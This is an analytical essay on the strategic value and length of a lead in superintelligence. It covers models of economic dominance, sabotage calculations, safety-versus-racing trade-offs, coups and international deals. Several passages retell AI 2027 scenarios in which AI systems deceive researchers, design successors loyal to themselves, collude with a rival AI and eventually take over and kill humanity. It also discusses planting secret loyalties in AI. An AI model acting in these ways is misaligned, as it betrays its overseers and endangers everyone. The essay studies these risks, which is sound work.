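Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each fade at 15 per cent a year by themselves, so that a and c are both −0.15 and their product is 0.0225. The lead grows if b and r are both 0.2, because their product of 0.04 is larger than 0.0225, but it fades if both are 0.1, because their product is then only 0.01.

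When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on more of it. With fast investment, that happens when

b × m > a × (e + m)

Here e, which is negative, is how quickly the hardware gap fades, and m is how strongly extra income turns into hardware. Sytsma sets m between 0.003 and 0.1, which corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 per cent of national output on AI infrastructure each year. If a is −0.15, e is −0.2 and m is 0.05, the lead grows as long as b is above 0.45. If m is only 0.01, b would have to be above 2.85, and the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader only if it invests an enormous share of its income.

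Sytsma's 4,000 simulations each cover 20 years, with most of the numbers chosen at random from wide ranges. These are the results for economies in which investment responds quickly:

| Initial head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
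| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more common, but it hardly affects how often the lead fades. Slower investment reduces the figures in the last column to between 39 and 58 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they should not be read as the chance that a leader will become dominant. He draws *a* uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which means research should be self-reinforcing in five-eighths of the simulations, or about 2,500. The leader became 100 times as rich in 1,942 of those, or roughly 78 per cent, but in only about 5 per cent of the other 1,500 or so.

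Nobody has measured *a* for AI that does its own research. Sytsma bases his upper limit on an estimate that software improvements currently have the same effect as doubling compute every six months. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of spreading to the follower. This gives a value of about 0.5. The quarter is a guess, and if all of the speed-up spread to the follower, the gap would not reinforce itself.

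Even in the fastest simulations, a large economic gap takes much longer to open than a six-month monopoly would last. According to Sytsma's summary of his work, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about ten years when research sped up further research, although some cases took only three. The follower might therefore get its own superintelligence six months after the leader and still be a hundred times poorer ten years later. Sytsma makes a similar point about DeepSeek, whose efficient model narrowed the capability gap without giving China as many chips or making its businesses use more AI.

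Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower starts to resist once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest package restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed both its research and its construction of new hardware. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8 per cent of cases where research wasn't self-reinforcing, but in only 11.5 per cent where it was. A package that limited where the leader could use its AI, for instance by keeping it out of allied countries' markets, prevented the gap in 19.3 and 0.8 per cent of those cases respectively. Weaker measures taken early generally worked better than strong ones taken late.

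These results also apply to sabotage by the leader, because slowing the follower has the same effect on the gaps as speeding up the leader. If a is positive, a single early act of sabotage can widen the gap permanently. If every feedback is too weak to sustain a lead, the leader has to keep sabotaging the follower, because the gap starts to close as soon as the sabotage stops.

The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that both sides keep control of it. It leaves out third countries, which could help the follower or overtake both sides. It also keeps the strength of each feedback constant, so a gap that starts growing never stops. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the leader would end up with a very large but finite lead.

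### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Sytsma cites 2025 work by Tom Davidson of Forethought, who argues that a country could come to dominate the others just by growing faster. As a rough illustration, suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output gets superintelligence and then doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows at 3 per cent. It would produce half of the world's output after about 20 months and 90 per cent after five years.

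If its monopoly ended after six months, however, its share would have risen only from 25 to about 32 per cent. To reach half in that time, it would have to double its output every 3.7 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an explosion in technology to lead to one in industry, but a country would first have to build the factories and power stations. It therefore seems unlikely to outgrow everyone else during a short monopoly.

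The leader's share of world output could keep growing after its monopoly ends. Shares stay constant if every economy grows at the same rate, but a larger economy may grow faster because it can run more AI researchers. Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world with 40 per cent, and each side's growth rate is proportional to its output. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, the rest of the world's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader's share is 86 per cent.

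In this example, the leader needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the others if they share technology and grow as one economy. If they grow separately, it only has to start out larger than each of them. A coalition could therefore stop a country with a quarter of the world's output from outgrowing everyone, even if no member could do so alone. This is a better argument for coalitions than the one about pooling secrets, because members could share technology through ordinary trade without bringing all their best researchers together.

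### Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

Developers already use AI to write programs and run experiments, but this doesn't necessarily widen anyone's lead. If the follower's tools are almost as good as the leader's, both speed up by about as much.

The effect on speed also depends on what AI can't yet do. If AI does half the work of a research project instantly and the other half takes as long as before, the project takes half the time. AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly to make research ten times as fast, and 99 per cent to make it a hundred times as fast. A laboratory could automate most of its programming and still spend most of its time waiting for training runs to finish.

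The public record up to late 2026 shows rapid progress but no clear sign that being ahead helps a company pull further ahead. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, but this is only weak evidence because nobody knows whether a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. Stronger evidence is that the leading companies have kept overtaking each other on the index. If being ahead already helped a company extend its lead, the same company should be staying in front for longer and longer.

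All this evidence comes from released models, so it might not show a feedback loop inside one company. That feedback could also strengthen quite suddenly. Raising AI's share of the work from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the speed of research, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the speed by ten. Years of close competition might therefore give a leader little basis for predicting the next six months.

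### How much time sabotage adds

Without sabotage, a monopoly on superintelligence lasts for the lead time, L. If each successful attack sets the follower back by d months, then n attacks extend the monopoly to

L + n × d

Suppose the lead, L, is six months, and the delay from each attack, d, is nine months, which might be the time needed to replace a damaged training centre. The leader gets superintelligence on 1 January, and the follower is due to get it on 1 July. One attack before July postpones that date to 1 April of the following year. A second attack before then postpones it to 1 January of the year after that. To keep its monopoly, the leader must attack at least once every nine months on average. If it attacked only once a year, each January, the follower would finish just as the third attack was due.

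The extra time also increases the leader's advantage in capability. If capability doubles every three months, a six-month lead makes the leader four times as capable as the follower. A 15-month lead makes it 32 times as capable, if neither has reached a limit. The first attack could therefore make the second much easier.

The next table shows how many successful attacks the leader would need for a ten-year monopoly if it started with a six-month lead. The last column assumes that each attack has a 90 per cent chance of success and that the leader gets only one try at each.

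| Setback from each attack | Attacks needed | Chance that all of them succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 38 | 2% |
| 9 months | 13 | 25% |
| 24 months | 5 | 59% |
| 36 months | 4 | 66% |

If each attack has an 80 per cent chance of success and each success sets rivals back nine months, a leader that keeps attacking until an attack fails would hold its monopoly for about three and a half years on average. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, the average is 15 months. These figures don't account for retaliation. If each attack also carries a 10 per cent risk of war, as in the earlier model, the combined risk over thirteen attacks is about 75 per cent.

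A monopoly is harder to prolong when there are several followers. If the closest two are 6 and 8 months behind, delaying the first by nine months adds only two months to the monopoly. To gain more, the leader has to attack both. With three followers 6, 8 and 11 months behind, a ten-year monopoly would require 39 successful attacks, each causing a nine-month delay, unless a single attack could hit more than one project.

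### Why later attacks may achieve less

The calculation treats every setback as equal, but a follower can learn from an attack. Suppose the first attack delays the follower by nine months, and each later delay is two-thirds as long as the one before, because the follower improves its security and keeps better backups. The delays are then 9, 6, 4 and so on, and their total can never exceed 27 months. Even a leader whose attacks always succeeded couldn't keep its monopoly for more than 33 months. There is no reliable value for d from past attacks on the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes, since experts still disagree about how long those attacks delayed them.

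Spreading a project over several sites reduces the damage. If the follower has ten equal data centres and loses three, it still has 70 per cent of its computing power. If its remaining work depends only on compute, work that would have taken six months now takes about 8.6, so the setback is 2.6 months instead of nine. The follower would probably lose some efficiency by splitting its training runs, but it might accept this to survive an attack. Hiding a site from the leader could protect it completely.

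Reductions in the compute needed for training have a similar effect. Suppose an attack leaves the follower with a third of its chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the follower can do the same work with its remaining chips after a year. At the 60-fold annual rate that Aaron Scher proposed, this takes a little over three months. The follower may also be able to improve its algorithms while it waits for new chips, and if so, it doesn't lose all of that time.

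Faster AI progress would shorten the delays from some kinds of sabotage but not others. If covert tampering spoils a month of research and the follower then starts to work ten times as fast, it can repeat that research in three days. It probably can't pour concrete or connect a power line ten times as fast. During a rapid takeoff, a leader that wanted long delays would therefore have more reason to attack buildings and equipment than software, even though such attacks carry a greater risk of war.

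### How control of chips could make them achieve more

If the leader can stop the follower from buying replacement chips, a strike that would have set the follower back nine months might set it back three years. The two measures strengthen each other because the follower can keep using its existing chips if the leader only blocks new purchases, and can replace the chips it loses if the leader only carries out a strike.

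The leader may also get better at sabotage as its AI improves. Suppose the first attack sets the follower back nine months, and each later attack sets it back one and a half times as long as the one before. Five attacks would then delay the follower by almost ten years in total, compared with less than four if every setback were nine months. The fifth attack alone would set the follower back nearly four years, perhaps because it could no longer get modern chips at all.

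Control of chips would also let the leader delay all its followers at once instead of attacking each project separately, since they all depend on much the same factories. If the leader could also track every large shipment of chips, it would have a much better chance of finding a hidden data centre before anyone finished building it.

No company or country has that much control today, and an attempt to seize or cut off Taiwan's chip production could start a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent any one actor from gaining too much power. This would make it harder for a leading developer in one of those countries to cut off the others, but a group of those countries acting together could still cut off everyone else.

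## How the length of a monopoly changes the outcome

If control of chips stretched a six-month monopoly to ten years, the holder would have twenty times as long to use it. The holder could spend that time making its AI safe, which would help everyone. It could also take power at home. Rivals who saw a ten-year monopoly coming would have more reason to attack before it began.

### How much safety a lead can buy

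*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

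A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, the teams differ so much in capability that cutting precautions rarely changes the winner.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The best team always wins, and its safety level is

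s = Δ/e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. For example, if Δ is 0.25 and e is 0.5, the leader takes half of the possible precautions. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.25, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.25. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 per cent chance of living with a rival's safe AI, which is worth 0.5 to it, so it can expect 0.25 either way. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better to cut its precautions and win.

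The model measures the lead, Δ, in units of capability, but it can easily be converted to time. If complete precautions take six months and enmity is total, a leader with a three-month lead adopts half of them and has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With a six-month lead, it adopts all of them. Sabotage that extended the lead from three months to six would therefore make the leader's AI safe. But sabotage probably also makes the follower hate the leader more. If it raises enmity, e, from 0.5 to 1, it has to double the lead to keep the leader as careful as before.

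Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less about each other. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

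More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

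In the model, it is always safest for developers not to know how far apart they are, which complicates the case for inspections. Finding a wide gap would reduce the pressure on the leader to race, but finding a narrow one would push it to cut precautions.

Two later economic models deal with firms or states that choose when to deploy their AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that the fear of coming second can make players deploy as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large the catastrophe would be. Suppose, for example, that any superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and that the rival will deploy its own next week. If the leader waits, it loses the prize and faces the same 20 per cent risk, so the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to its choice. A leader whose rival is two years behind can avoid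 the risk for two years by waiting, so it has a reason to consider how bad the catastrophe would be.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives a formula for a similar choice. A finished system is worth

π/(r + λ)

where π is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and λ is the yearly chance that something ends the profits for good. Suppose r is 5 per cent and λ, which here is the risk of an AI disaster, is 15 per cent. If another year of safety work would cut λ to 10 per cent, a company should do the work unless the delay costs it more than a quarter of its future profits (ignoring the income it loses during the year itself). A company with a three-year lead would probably lose much less than that. A company with a six-month lead would lose first place, and might lose most of its customers.

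### Spending the lead on safety

Contrary to what these models assume, a leader could keep its entire lead as a commercial or military advantage and take no extra precautions. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two AI safety researchers, have worked out how a more responsible leader might use its lead.

Timewell's *ai 2040 forecast explained* lists five plans, which differ in how much time the leader has and how it gets that time: a verified deal between the United States and China (Plan A), sabotage of China's projects (Plan B), spending some of the lead on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). Under Plan D, the safety staff may be unable to slow the company down and have to do what they can while it races.

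Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C, which the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises, assumes that a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its AI until the system can take over AI research, including the work of making its successors safe. It waits until then to pause because a more capable system can do more safety research in the same time. The company uses most of its lead to align the system, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. It then hands the research over to the AI, with some of the lead left so that the AI can build its successors carefully. A company with a nine-month lead might pause for seven months and keep two.

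Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because a few months may be too short to solve alignment. After the handover, the AI would still have to deal with careless competitors. If it has found a way to make AI safe that takes little extra time or money, the company can give the method to everyone. If the method takes much more, competitors in a hurry won't use it, so the leader has to stay ahead of them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them, such as by hacking or by planting secret loyalties in their AI. The length of monopoly the leader needs therefore depends partly on how much time and money safety takes. If it takes little, the leader could safely give up its monopoly within weeks.

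The roadmap also covers cases in which the leader gives up little by slowing down. If Chinese developers mainly advance by stealing American models, an American company that slows down slows them down too. A company could even stop improving its AI, let others overtake it and offer them its safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might look obviously right in hindsight, but they doubt any chief executive would agree to it.

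### The two-month lead in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine this decision in *AI 2027*. In their story, the American company OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that is far better than people at AI research. By October 2027, some of OpenBrain's researchers suspect that Agent-4 is deceiving them. The Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. If it does, America would lose its lead unless the government could negotiate a last-minute treaty or sabotage DeepCent, probably with missiles.

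In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 instead of obeying people. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart in 2029. Together they create an AI that kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The replacement is easier to monitor but speeds up research only 20-fold, against Agent-4's 70-fold, and DeepCent has caught up by December. OpenBrain gets ahead again because the President has made five other American companies sell it most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow the Chinese project by 25 per cent and later by 40 per cent.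 OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with an AI that seems to be under control.

OpenBrain has the same two-month lead in both endings, so the outcome depends on whether the committee uses it to slow down. The lead makes slowing down possible, but only just. Two months is long enough to expose Agent-4 but not to build a safe replacement of equal ability, and the slowdown would have put a dangerous Chinese AI ahead if America had not had five times as much compute. DeepCent ends up with a misaligned AI partly because it can't slow down without falling further behind, and American sabotage adds to that pressure.

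The slowdown ending is a story and not evidence that a two-month pause would work. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added this one to show how things might go better. They state that it isn't a recommendation.

### More time to seize power

Rodriguez and Cox, of 80,000 Hours, describe the two outcomes of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Even the better one leaves a small committee in charge of the most powerful system in the world.

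Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, co-written by Tom Davidson, argues that AI could remove this need. Leaders could use the obedient AI staff and secret loyalties described earlier. They could also keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might stop them. A monopoly makes this last method much more effective, because no outsider has an equally good AI to detect or resist the plot.

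A longer monopoly also gives the plotters more time to build robots and entrench their control. In *AI 2027*, converting a tenth of American car factories would produce perhaps 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, matching the roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops in the United States would take 13 months. A six-month monopoly would be too short for that, although a faster build-up or a coup by software and persuasion alone might still succeed. With ten years, the holder could put loyal AI into the army, the police and the courts, and then use it to guard against later challengers. The AI wouldn't retire or change its loyalties, so the arrangement could outlast everyone who set it up.

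A long monopoly has some advantages over a short one. With years to react, a parliament can pass laws, courts can hear cases and employees can find out what their employer is doing. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few committee members fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because researchers can read the AI's reasoning and might notice a hidden loyalty. The committee also lets every member read the others' conversations with the AI. Safeguards like these take time to design, and a developer or government that expects its monopoly to last only two weeks may not try.

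Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that this danger weakens one of the main arguments for an American monopoly, that it would protect democracy from China. A system that can defeat any foreign army could also help whoever controls it take over the United States. They add that a government in a race would build the system quickly and secretly, so the public would have no say in whom the system obeys.

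Forethought has also analysed whether Western countries should merge their efforts into a single project. It finds the effect on racing unclear, since a merger would end competition between Western companies but might alarm China. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project could more easily pay for strong protection but would be a more tempting target. Forethought tentatively opposes a merger because it would concentrate too much power. Armstrong and colleagues instead advise reducing the number of teams, because their model includes the risk of accidents but not of coups. A merger therefore looks better to people who worry more about losing control of AI than about the people in charge of it.

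### Whether a long lead invites war

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But if China and Russia know it, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival, particularly if it could stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. They might then risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the project is finished.

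The leader could avoid such an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence can do, but then they wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to hurry. The leader could try to hide its progress, but a huge project would be hard to conceal. Its rivals might also hold back because they thought they could still win. Katzke and Futerman say this would require a very close race, in which the leader had no time to spare for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's work by spying, its lead won't last, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

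Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the most dangerous situation is a close race in which both sides cut corners. With a healthy lead, the United States could give up some of its advantage when necessary, for instance to spend several extra months on alignment at the most dangerous point. He also expects a clear lead to help diplomacy. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted safety rules.

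Both arguments treat a close race as bad for safety. They differ on how a rival would respond to a wide gap, and history is only a limited guide. The Soviet Union put up with the American nuclear monopoly for four years, but it had a large army in Europe and expected to get its own bomb. A government facing a monopoly that might never end would have less reason to be patient. Aschenbrenner's plan seems most likely to work if the leader offers generous terms early, before its rivals conclude that they have nothing to lose.

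Katzke and Futerman also dispute that a race is inevitable. In one example, two countries each get a payoff of 10 if both refrain from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. Inspections could therefore give countries enough confidence to hold back even if they were far from perfect.

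That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, a country does better to hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will too. If the payoff is more than 10, each country does better to race whatever the other does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because the winner might suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A government that trusts both its AI and itself would choose a much higher one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the view that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and adds that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race.

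### A monopoly of a few days

A leader whose monopoly lasted only a few days could not finish much safety research or build anything large. It could release its system, hide it, or use it immediately against the projects behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued that whoever first has an AI it can control should use it for a "pivotal act", one action large enough to stop anyone else from building an uncontrolled superintelligence. His usual example is an AI that destroys the world's advanced AI chips, though he offers this as a stand-in and not as a plan. He thinks that without such an act, a less careful developer would soon build a superintelligence that killed everyone. He also thinks making an AI safe enough for one limited task would be easier than making one that could safely run the world.

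The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that a company's plan to disable every other project by force does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other companies and governments have good reason to fear such a company, and may race harder or attack it first. The company's own staff would also have to trust one another with enormous power. Critch would rather have many institutions share the work of making AI safe. For example, a company could show governments convincingly how dangerous AI had become and leave it to them to restrict the hardware.

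Critch seems right about how a company should behave in the years before superintelligence, since planning a pivotal act could shorten the lead that the act depends on. His alternative is less useful to a company that already has superintelligence and expects a reckless rival to finish next week, because governments rarely reach agreements that quickly. But a pivotal act might not work for long either. If the chip factories survived, other developers could start again, so the leader would have to destroy the factories as well or keep watching everyone, which would turn a single act into an indefinite monopoly.

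Yudkowsky has also proposed that states should do the enforcing. In a 2023 TIME article that Katzke and Futerman quote, he says that countries that have agreed to stop should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would often be necessary, because governments that understood the danger of a race would have little reason to break the agreement. Public enforcement of a known rule would be less frightening than a secret plan by one company, though a country outside the agreement might still go to war over it.

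### Months and years

A leader with a six-month monopoly can do most of what Plan C requires. It can pause, study its system and show the results to governments. It can also attack its rivals' networks, but it would still be vulnerable to retaliation and would need other countries to cooperate. These constraints limit what it can do with its advantage and give it a reason to bargain.

A monopoly lasting several years would allow slower and possibly safer ways to handle superintelligence. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss copying human minds into computers so that people could supervise AI at its own speed. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* gives a very tentative guess that this might take three to five years with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. That makes it almost hopeless for a company that is a few months ahead, though a government with a five-year lead could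 at least try.

The same five years would be enough to build a robot army and defences against nuclear missiles. Rivals could watch much of the construction and would know roughly when they would lose the ability to retaliate. A lead of several years therefore gives the leader much more time for safety work than a lead of several months, but probably carries a greater risk of war, unless the leader can show that it isn't using the time to arm itself.

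### An indefinite monopoly

In MIRI's US National Project scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. The government would have to stay ahead, stop spies from stealing its models, avoid or survive an attack by its rivals, and keep control of its own AI. It would then have to avoid abusing its power for as long as the monopoly lasted. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the plan would have a 33 per cent chance.

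The main attraction of the plan is that, once it had succeeded, the government could take 50 years over the next system, because nobody else would be allowed to build one. But a permanent monopoly would leave nobody outside it who could correct a mistake. If the government had wrongly decided that its AI was safe, or if a president refused to leave office, there would be no second superintelligence to help anyone resist. MIRI prefers the internationally agreed halt described earlier, which would also give researchers time but would not put one country in charge.

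If instead nobody can reliably control a superintelligence, a government monopoly of any length would be useful only if the government used weaker AI that it could control to enforce a halt. If it built superintelligence anyway, the AI would hold the monopoly. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI that eventually kills everyone waits a long time before it acts, because more power makes it more certain of winning. The public sees several prosperous years and takes them as a sign that the AI is safe.

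### When to trade the monopoly for an agreement

The discussion of whether a leader would attack used a simple model in which a monopoly is worth 1 and war is worth 0. The same model can show when a leader should give up its monopoly. Suppose that losing control of AI is as bad as war, and that a leader who holds on has a 15 per cent chance of losing control and an independent 10 per cent chance of war. Holding on is then worth 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77. Suppose also that an agreement would cut the combined risk to 5 per cent but require the leader to share power. The leader should accept if it values shared power at more than about 0.81.

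If the chance of losing control is 40 per cent, the leader should accept any share it values at more than about 0.57. A leader who values half of everything at only 0.5 would accept half only if the risk of losing control were above about 47 per cent. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and rich should accept at a much lower risk.

A leader can probably get the best terms while its lead is obvious but not yet safe from attack, because its rivals are frightened enough to make concessions and it still has something to fear from them. But a leader in this position may see no reason to negotiate. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

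Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project now recommends making a deal much earlier. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan has several companies in several countries develop AI slowly under a verified agreement, spreading changes that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, so the two countries could give up the race without giving up most of the wealth. They would still have to agree on who gives up what first, a dispute that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

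Who holds the monopoly affects whether such a deal is possible. A company can promise to slow down or share its methods, but it can't sign a treaty or inspect data centres in another country. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government that took the danger seriously enough to make a deal with China would leave superintelligence in private hands. A company that wants an agreement may therefore have to hand its system over to its government, which could then keep the monopoly for itself.

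An AI system that nobody controls could make agreements of its own. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China to OpenBrain's AI in return for resources. In the race ending, the two countries replace their systems with a new AI that is supposed to serve both peoples but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. Governments that used superintelligent advisers to negotiate a treaty could not trust it until they had established that they controlled those advisers.
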